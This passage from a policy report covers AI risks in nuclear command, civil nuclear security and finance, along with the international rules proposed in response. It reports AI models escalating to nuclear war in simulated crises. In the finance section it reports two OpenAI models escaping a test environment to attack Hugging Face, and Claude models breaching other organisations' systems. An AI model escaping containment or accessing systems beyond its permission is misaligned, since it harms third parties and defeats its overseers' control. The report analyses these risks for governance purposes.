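The last column reflects three cases of all-out war, two of them accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

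Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios. The result may still be relevant to nuclear command, where a warning of incoming missiles also sets a deadline.

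The models' forecasts also matter because a government might plausibly use AI to predict what an enemy will do. The forecasts were often accurate, but some of the most important ones were wrong. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 attacked. In one of them, Gemini wrote that the empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, yet still forecast only another threat. A briefing like that would reassure a leader just before an attack.

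The experiment cannot show how likely a real war is. No government is known to have proposed letting a chatbot order a nuclear strike, and a real leader has military staff, allies and a population that would die. Every game ended with a winner, and Payne described one of the two states as having a risk-taking leader, which may have encouraged aggression. The experiment also included only 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three models.

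People also did not play the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results are better evidence for the narrower point that a government buying a general-purpose model to advise its staff cannot assume the model will tend to advise caution.

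### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the two countries had said so together. But the statement is a political promise that doesn't define control or provide any means of verification. Biden left office two months later, and a successor could drop the promise without notice.

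In December 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of the statement and urged other states to make similar declarations. It also cited a broader promise by Britain and France, which covers every action critical to "informing and executing" the decision.

The difference in wording matters. Suppose AI software alone judged that an attack was under way, and a president then had four minutes to respond. A person would still make the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but nobody would have controlled the judgement behind it. The British and French wording seems to rule out such an arrangement.

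In the annual defence act of December 2024, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This domestic rule is somewhat firmer than the Lima statement because a president could not simply set it aside, though a later Congress could change it.

The Assembly's resolution is the broadest, demanding human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar AI from independently initiating a decision to use these weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

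Mexico proposed the resolution, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which are nuclear-armed states. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained, because *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained.

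On the same day, the Assembly passed a companion resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

| Nuclear-armed states | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | Resolution on military AI in general | Promise of human control that the Assembly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | With China, 2024 |
| China | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain | With the United States, 2024 |
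| Britain, France | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | Joint long-standing policy |
| Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against | None |
| India, Pakistan | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain | None |

Britain and France opposed a demand much like their own stated policy, so the votes do not show that nuclear-armed states want AI to launch missiles. One likely reason for the opposition is that the resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which states that rely on deterrence reject. Nuclear-armed states may also dislike letting countries without such weapons set rules for secret command systems.

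The United States objected to international control of AI itself. It had supported an earlier version of the companion resolution in 2024, but a year later, Klare reports, its delegation warned that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. That objection concerned military AI in general and would apply to almost any global rule.

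Diplomats have made little progress since. In 2026 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which include five of the nine nuclear-armed states, held a review conference. Herzog and colleagues point out that negotiators removed the specific language on AI from the final draft of the outcome document. The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a passage.

UN members and non-governmental organisations held an informal exchange of views in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In October the UN announced another initiative on military uses of AI, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports.

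On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). Melissa Parke, who leads a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, said the conference had still influenced them. She cited a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a broader French law on compensation for test victims. These measures address past harm and do not change how a government commands its weapons.

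### A pact among nine

If all 118 states that voted for the resolution adopted it, no additional warheads would come under human control. A rule on nuclear command needs the consent of the nine governments that have nuclear weapons, which makes it quite different from a common minimum standard for every country.

Nine nuclear-armed states is a manageable number for an agreement. Nuclear command is also not a pure weakest-link risk, because an agreement among only some of them would still help. If the United States and China keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons, a war between them becomes less likely, even if North Korea refuses to join. India and Pakistan, neighbours whose missiles could reach each other in minutes, could make their own agreement.

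Much of the rule is in each government's own interest, because no leader wants a software fault to start a war. In the terms of the ten-state example, the rule might hold by trust alone if automation brought no advantage, but a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Payne also cites experimental research suggesting that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

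Fallout and smoke from a nuclear war would reach countries that had no part in it, and a large war could damage harvests across the world. No state can protect itself alone, because no existing missile defence could stop a large attack. All countries therefore have strong reasons to want a rule.

The main weakness of a binding promise of human control is that it would be hard to verify. An inspector who could establish what role AI plays in a country's warning system would also learn how to deceive or disable that system, so no nuclear power is likely to let one in. Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date, since engineers can replace software overnight. The promise would therefore rest largely on trust, as existing political promises do.

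Some related measures are easier to check. Governments can publish their doctrine, notify one another of missile tests and keep hotlines open for explaining an accident. They can also give themselves more time by keeping missiles in a state that takes crews hours to make ready. A false warning would then be less dangerous, whether it came from an AI program, a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds. Rivals could check some of these steps, such as storing warheads away from missiles, without seeing any software. But nuclear powers have resisted keeping missiles hours from readiness for decades because they fear that an enemy could destroy weapons that are not ready to fire.

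States without nuclear weapons still have some influence. Several host American or Russian warheads, or radars that feed the warning systems, and could attach conditions to hosting them. They can also keep the subject on the agenda, and RSIS regards the 2025 resolution as a useful platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more reserved, calling the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

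### Attacks on civil plants and material

Civil nuclear sites face two main dangers. Someone could steal material for a bomb, or sabotage a plant so that it releases radiation. Only about two dozen countries hold significant amounts of the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, but sabotage is possible wherever there is a reactor or a store of spent fuel.

AI cannot supply the uranium or plutonium for a weapon, and anyone trying to steal either would still have to get past guards, even with perfect instructions. Herzog and colleagues cite researchers who warn that AI may eventually help states seeking nuclear weapons overcome some technical obstacles. That concern applies mostly to governments with large programmes, which already employ engineers.

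Malicious software can also disrupt nuclear facilities. In 2003 a worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor had been out of operation for months, so nobody was in danger. Stuxnet, a program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, even though the plant's control systems had no connection to the internet.

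Stuxnet took skilled teams and probably years of work. AI may reduce the skill and time such an attack requires. Herzog and colleagues note that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. Nuclear plant operators can use the same ability to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. But plants replace equipment slowly, and a safety regulator may take months to approve a fix for a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a day.

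A cyberattack alone would probably not cause a large radiation release. Many reactors have safety equipment that does not depend on software, and operators can shut them down by hand. Herzog and colleagues worry more about combined attacks, in which digital, physical and information operations support one another. Hackers might switch off cameras and jam electronic locks while intruders cut through a fence, and false messages in a manager's voice might send the guards to the wrong gate. AI could help a small group with each of these steps.

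### What the law of physical protection requires

Civil nuclear security already has binding common minimum standards. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, required states to protect civil nuclear material during international transport and to treat its theft as a crime. It had few provisions on protection within a country. In 2005 the parties agreed an amendment that extended the duty of protection to civil facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and did not enter into force until May 2016, nearly eleven years later.

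Under the amended convention, each state must maintain a system to protect its civil nuclear sites against theft and sabotage, recover missing material and limit the effects of an attack. It must have laws for this purpose and an authority to apply them. It must also criminalize sabotage and smuggling, and either prosecute or extradite suspects. If someone steals material, the state must take steps to inform other countries that appear affected.

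The convention does not mention AI, but it defines sabotage as any deliberate act against a site or its material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. This definition covers a cyberattack planned with the help of AI as well as a bombing. Drafters of a minimum standard for AI could take the same approach, because rules that describe a harm tend to last longer than rules that describe a particular tool.

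One of the convention's twelve fundamental principles is that a state should base its protection on its *current* evaluation of the threat. A government that ignored what AI can do for attackers would arguably fall short of this. But states have to apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which gives them considerable discretion.

Most of the detailed standards are voluntary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, recommends how to guard different kinds of material and how to plan for particular attackers. In its main recommendations, from 2011, it advises operators to protect the computers used for safety, security and nuclear material accounting against cyberattack. States may ignore this advice, although some write it into law and some suppliers of nuclear technology require it in their contracts.

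Outside checking is voluntary too. The IAEA sends experts to review a country's nuclear security only if that country invites them, and the government decides whether to publish the results. The agency's safeguards inspectors check that states do not divert civil material to weapons, but they do not assess physical security. Another IAEA scheme has collected more than 4,000 reports of lost, stolen or smuggled material since 1993. It shows that states will share embarrassing information without a legal duty, though nobody knows how much they leave out.

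More than 130 states have joined the amendment, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Several governments that opposed the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command have therefore accepted a binding international rule on nuclear security. Agreement was easier because the convention excludes material and sites used for military purposes, and each state sets its own level of protection.

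The need for common rules is clearest for theft of nuclear material. A gang can pick the least guarded store in the world and use what it steals anywhere, so theft is close to a pure weakest-link risk among the countries that hold the material. The effects of sabotage are more local, but radiation can still travel far. Some sheep farms in Wales remained under restrictions until 2012 because of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. An attack that only stops a reactor from producing electricity mainly affects the country that loses the power and any neighbours that buy it.

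A state can do a great deal to protect its own nuclear plants, but almost nothing about a badly guarded store of nuclear material abroad except offer help. Outsiders can check whether a country has the required laws and an authority to apply them, and they can ask whether it has invited a review. They cannot demand the guards' routes or the layout of a plant's network, because publishing such details would help attackers.

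To address AI, states probably need to update existing nuclear security arrangements more than they need a new treaty. They could agree to review their assumptions about attackers whenever AI models pass an agreed threshold for hacking ability, and to test plant computers with the best models available to defenders. They could also add attempted cyberattacks to the confidential reports they already share. Poorer countries would need money and staff for this, and the IAEA funds much of its security work from voluntary contributions.

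The convention does much less about attacks by governments. It does not cover what armed forces do in an armed conflict, and it leaves their other official duties largely to the rest of international law. India and Pakistan filled part of this gap in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these installations, even in years of severe crisis. The agreement predates the era of cyberattacks, but it can reasonably cover them because it forbids any action aimed at damaging an installation.

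## Finance: AI attacks on shared systems and the example of bank capital rules

Most countries already apply minimum bank capital rules without a treaty, and supporters of AI rules want something similar. Finance is also unusually exposed to AI, because banks in different countries lend to one another, settle payments through the same networks and run much of the same software. Trouble at one bank can therefore reach others within hours.

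AI could cause a cross-border financial shock in three main ways. Attackers could use it against software that many banks share. Many firms could rely on the same few AI models or suppliers, and these could fail. Or automated traders could all react to bad news in the same way and turn a fall in prices into a crash. The evidence is much stronger for attacks than for the other two.

### Attacks on shared software

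In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for transfers. They tried to take nearly $1 billion from the bank's account in New York and got $81 million, much of which disappeared through casinos in the Philippines. SWIFT's core network had no fault, but weak security at one member bank was enough for the theft to succeed.

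A weakness in shared software can do wider damage. In January 2023 criminals attacked ION, whose software processes trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Banks and brokers in Europe and the United States had to process trades by hand, and an American regulator had to delay its weekly trading figures. Neither attack depended on AI.

AI makes such attacks cheaper and faster. Staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in their bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, solved 71.4 per cent. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, both models gained full control in some of their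 ten attempts.

The bulletin puts the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These prices are per attempt, and weaker models probably fail more often. Unlike a bank, the simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the intruder.

Statistics on software flaws are harder to interpret. Researchers published about ten critical flaws a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the count also reflects the growth of the software industry and security research. Some of the rise may be good news, because defenders find flaws too. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed six times as many security bugs per month as before.

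Attackers and defenders can use the same models, but a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore think the costs may favour attackers. Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, considers the balance uncertain.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

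The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but of a known type, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. No AI-aided attack is known to have set off a financial crisis.

Some attacks have had no human attacker. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic then checked its records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had breached another organisation's systems. Incident reporting would cover such accidents, which a rule aimed only at criminals would miss.

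### Common suppliers and automated traders

A shared supplier can fail without any attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks, airlines and hospitals. AI may make such accidents more common by forcing companies to repair software in a hurry. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 to watch for threats to the financial system, warned in June that repairs may add to the problems if they are "rushed or poorly executed" (FSB, 2026).

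Dependence on the same AI models is a newer and less certain danger. If hundreds of banks used one model to judge loans, they might all make the same mistake at once. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that AI is deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers. But nobody knows how much banks depend on any one model. In October 2025, the FSB found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

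Since January 2025, EU law has allowed authorities to oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. In November 2025 they listed the first 19, which include the largest cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 6 May 2010 the main American share index fell about 9 per cent below its opening level and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the collapse to a fund's automated selling program and to high-speed traders whose programs reacted to it. Those programs followed fairly simple rules, so the episode provides little evidence about modern AI.

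More recent evidence is mixed. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed funds took more than a year. Some of the AI-driven funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which raises the possibility of herd-like selling.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had, but the researchers could make them herd by telling them to maximise profit.

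Similar trading strategies can also be dangerous without AI. The Bank of England notes that heavily indebted hedge funds make similar trades in government bonds across several countries, and that their selling helped push up French borrowing costs in 2026. It does not blame AI, and the effects on other markets were limited. Exchanges can already halt trading when prices fall too fast, so the danger from similar trading strategies adds little to the case for global AI rules.

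Authorities also worry about companies' borrowing to build AI. After its November 2026 meeting in Basel, the FSB warned of defaults if AI earnings disappoint, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). A resulting crash could cross borders, but it would come from bad loans, which bank supervisors can address without any rule on what an AI model may do.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

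Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. The general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic feared that the model could power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). It therefore gave selected organisations early access under a programme called Project Glasswing.

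WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. All eleven are American, and JPMorganChase is the only bank.

Starting with the big software makers was sensible. When Microsoft repairs a flaw, every bank that installs the repair benefits, whether it is in Lagos or New York. Finding the flaw is close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, while installing the repair is a weakest-link problem. If 1,000 banks use a program and 99 per cent of them install the repair in time, ten are still open to attack. But banks also have their own software, which Microsoft and Apple had no reason to search for flaws.

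Defenders outside the United States had much less access. Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of the model on 13 April, so at least one foreign government could evaluate the model independently. But eurozone banks still had no access in July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* cites a Reuters report that the US administration's controlled rollout at one point limited access to US nationals.

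Supervisors therefore had to prepare banks for a tool that many banks could not try. On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) gave eurozone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks and told them to protect internet-connected systems first. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," said Frank Elderson, a member of its board, quoted in Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*.

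Other authorities were less prescriptive. In *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, Canepa contrasts the ECB's deadline with the softer tone of the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. In a joint statement in May, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judged that frontier models already exceeded the hacking ability of a skilled practitioner. The statement, which the FCA published, also singles out firms that have underinvested in basic security. Canada's bank supervisor linked its advice on Mythos to three existing guidelines. Officials in Singapore told financial institutions to redouble their efforts, Retail Banker International reports.

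Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in April, where most policymakers had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England and the FSB, as calling the model "a very serious challenge for all of us".

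At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB's members on the weaknesses it had found, according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*. Those members include both Chinese and American authorities, so finance may have the only established forum in which an American AI company could brief both governments on such a danger. However, a briefing is far less useful to a defender than access to the model.

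Anthropic's restriction gave defenders limited time. GPT-5.5 matched the model's hacking ability within weeks. UK Finance, a trade body for British banks, cites evidence from the AI Security Institute that open-weight models may lag only four to eight months behind. Anthropic later let organisations apply for access to newer Mythos models. A staged release mainly gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how many of them get the model and how quickly they act.

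A common floor could guarantee that head start to defenders in every country. It might require developers to offer early access, under strict security, to the suppliers and financial institutions on which other countries depend. But each additional user increases the risk of theft, and some governments would object to giving a powerful hacking tool to a rival's state-owned banks.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

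Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes and digital signatures, keeps payments private and proves who sent them. A flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic method affects every program that uses it, and users may have to replace the method, whereas an ordinary software flaw affects one program and its maker can repair it.

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and judged that there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the American standards institute NIST, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

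The companies supported the US government's call for a faster move to those standards. They plan to convert their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have also restricted access to the research. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026), they are adding safeguards to both their public and internal models to prevent such attacks.

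Holding back the details was probably right, because publication could have helped attackers before anyone had time to change systems. But the companies decided what to disclose, and when, in close consultation with only one government, although banks in other countries use much of the same cryptography. A bank that has upgraded may also have to keep supporting the old method to exchange payments with partners that have not.

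A minimum rule might require a developer to warn a designated authority in each affected country and set a common deadline for upgrading critical systems. Wider warnings would be risky, since a government could use them to attack before others had upgraded. The two companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research, so American secrecy does not ensure that others will remain ignorant.

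### From sound practices to global release rules

Bailey argued for global action in a letter to the G20 dated 28 August 2026. He wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", according to Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. He added that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the release of advanced models. According to FSB (2026), he mainly asked for steps to support safe and responsible release "on a global basis". Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that firms and suppliers should also prepare for disruption at several institutions at once.

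Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason for cooperation. Suppose finding a flaw costs a bank 10 and saves 4 each for that bank and fifty others that use the same software. The search would save 204 in total, but no bank would pay for it alone. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend coordinated scanning and cross-border information-sharing, while accepting that geopolitics will limit what governments tell one another about attackers.

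Some soft law already exists. In 2025 the FSB published a common format for reporting cyber incidents, so that a bank active in several countries can describe an attack the same way in each. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FSB sent the G20 a final set of sound practices for using AI in finance. The United States, which held the G20 presidency, had asked for them. The US administration, which rejects worldwide regulation of AI, was thus willing to sponsor international AI standards as long as they were voluntary and dealt with banks. The practices cover how banks adopt AI but not how developers release it.

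### How the Basel standards work

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets the best-known minimum standard in finance. Central bank governors created the committee in 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, so each member applies them through its own law. The EU does this through a regulation, and the United States does it through rules issued by its bank regulators.

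The main standard concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Since 1988 the Committee has required capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count in full and safer ones count for less. The table applies the 1988 weights to a simple bank.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
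|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 |

The bank needs capital of at least 12, which is 8 per cent of 150. A country may require more, and the later Basel III standards added further capital requirements on top of the 8 per cent.

Pressure played a large part in the original agreement. After the debt crisis of the early 1980s, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital but feared they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held less. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in January 1987. Other countries had reason to worry that their banks might have to meet it to operate in London and New York. A wider agreement followed in July 1988, with compliance due by the end of 1992.

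The standard thus solved the problem of the competitive gain in the ten-state example, because two countries that controlled access to the most important markets could make defection expensive for everyone else.

### Delay and dilution

The record since then is mixed. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), led by the former American regulator Randal Quarles, finds strong compliance with the standards that the Committee issued in 2010, though many countries applied them long after the deadline. A further set, issued in 2017, was due to be applied by January 2023. At the end of September 2025, Britain and the United States had not fully applied it. Britain planned to do so in January 2027, and the United States had set no date. The review expects Basel III to take nearly twenty years from its start to full application.

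Countries have also weakened the rules. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest mark, and the EU kept several of its exceptions to the rules. An American proposal of July 2023 would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent. After heavy lobbying, the Federal Reserve official in charge proposed a 9 per cent increase instead in September 2024, but that version also stalled.

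Banks can also weaken the standard themselves. From the 2000s, the Committee let large banks estimate some risk weights with their own models. If the bank in the table estimated a weight of 60 per cent for its company loans, its minimum capital would fall from 12 to 8.8 with no change in the loans it held. When the Committee asked large banks in 2013 to assess identical assets, their estimates differed enough to move some capital ratios by two percentage points in either direction. The 2017 standards limit how much banks can reduce their capital requirements in this way. AI developers that set and test their own capability thresholds could weaken a standard similarly.

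Meeting the minimum does not guarantee safety. Swiss authorities said on 15 March 2023 that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, and four days later they arranged its emergency sale. Still, the FSB concluded in its review that the reforms helped prevent a more severe banking crisis that year.

The review also finds that countries applied standards from just after the 2008 crisis more fully than later ones, and suggests that the recent crisis may have motivated them. That gives some support to Cooper's fear that states will wait for an AI disaster before they act.

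### Lists of countries that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies more on public embarrassment. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its 40 recommendations, which are not a treaty either. Experts from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work. Three times a year the FATF updates a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to correct serious faults under closer monitoring. The worst cases, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, are on a "black list".

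A listing costs a country money because foreign banks check its payments more closely or stop handling them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The threat seems to lead countries to change their laws. The FATF listed 23 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 all of them had reformed enough to be removed.

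Better laws have not always produced better results. By the FATF's count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but enforcement lagged well behind. The Philippines brought casinos under its money-laundering law in 2017, after the Bangladesh theft. The FATF still put the country on the grey list in 2021, partly over casinos, and removed it only in 2025. Politics also affects the lists. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

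### Incentives that AI lacks

Banks need access to foreign markets and to dollars, so other countries can punish weak banking rules. A country with weak AI rules faces no comparable loss, and its citizens can download an open-weight model even if other governments disapprove. Some proposed treaties would create such a penalty by certifying countries for AI.

Bank capital is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Risk weights have faults, but a capital ratio is calculated from audited accounts using a published formula. Lenders watch the ratio because they lose money if a bank fails, whereas the victims of an AI-aided attack may never have dealt with the developer and so had no chance to demand better safeguards. Bank supervisors can inspect a bank and withdraw its licence, but few countries have an agency with such powers over AI developers.

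Bank supervisors could agree that banks should buy frontier models only from developers that accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents. Because banks are large customers of AI companies, this would give developers a commercial reason to comply, without a treaty or a new regulator. It would not affect developers that sell nothing to banks, or anonymous users of models that are free to download.

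### The three questions applied to finance

An attack on shared software or cryptography crosses borders, and the failure of a supplier could too. The case for including every country is weaker than for contagious diseases, because a few financial centres and technology companies handle most of the traffic. But the Bangladesh theft shows that thieves can misuse the system through a poorly defended bank outside those centres.

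A state can do much to protect itself. If the British agency is right that good security practice stops nearly all current attacks, improving security at banks would achieve more in the short term than a global rule. But a state cannot repair a foreign supplier's software or prepare for a weakness that a foreign company has found and kept secret. Early warning and early access for defenders are therefore the parts of a common minimum standard that national action can least replace.

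Outsiders could check compliance with some of these rules quite easily. A bank knows whether a developer has given it access. Supervisors can hire testers to attack a bank's systems and share the overall result without revealing how the testers got in. It would be much harder to check whether governments disclose the flaws they find. The United States and Britain have published procedures for deciding when to keep a flaw secret so that their intelligence agencies can use it.

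## The common rules proposed by national leaders and the United Nations in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, national leaders and the United Nations each proposed common minimum rules for AI. On 21 September, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a one-page call for control of frontier AI models and invited other leaders to sign it. On 23 November, at the end of the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks. Neither proposal creates a binding rule. Together they contain six elements: testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reporting, capability thresholds, an international body that can convene states, and help for countries that cannot test AI models themselves.

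### What led to the proposals

In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. It listed voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitment to regulate, according to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). A month later, five former presidents and prime ministers, joined by AI researchers and others, rejected the claim that AI moves too fast for governments to regulate. Their declaration, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), covers much more than minimum rules for frontier models, including surveillance, disinformation, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

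The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and both were active by the summer of 2026. The Panel reviews research for governments, much as the UN's climate panel does, and has no power to make rules. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio gave the Panel's main warning shortly before the Dialogue opened in Geneva in July. Global Issues reports that, in his view, science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, either on its own or through malicious users.

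*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres told the opening session that the world's societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan and without consent". He also wanted wider access to AI for the billions of people who lack it, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Poorer countries have pressed both points since, though the two sometimes conflict.

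The Dialogue brought together 170 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of them had never before joined any discussion on AI. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the work on safety there with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they criticize the lack of a structured way for the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them to talk to one another. They ask for a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027.

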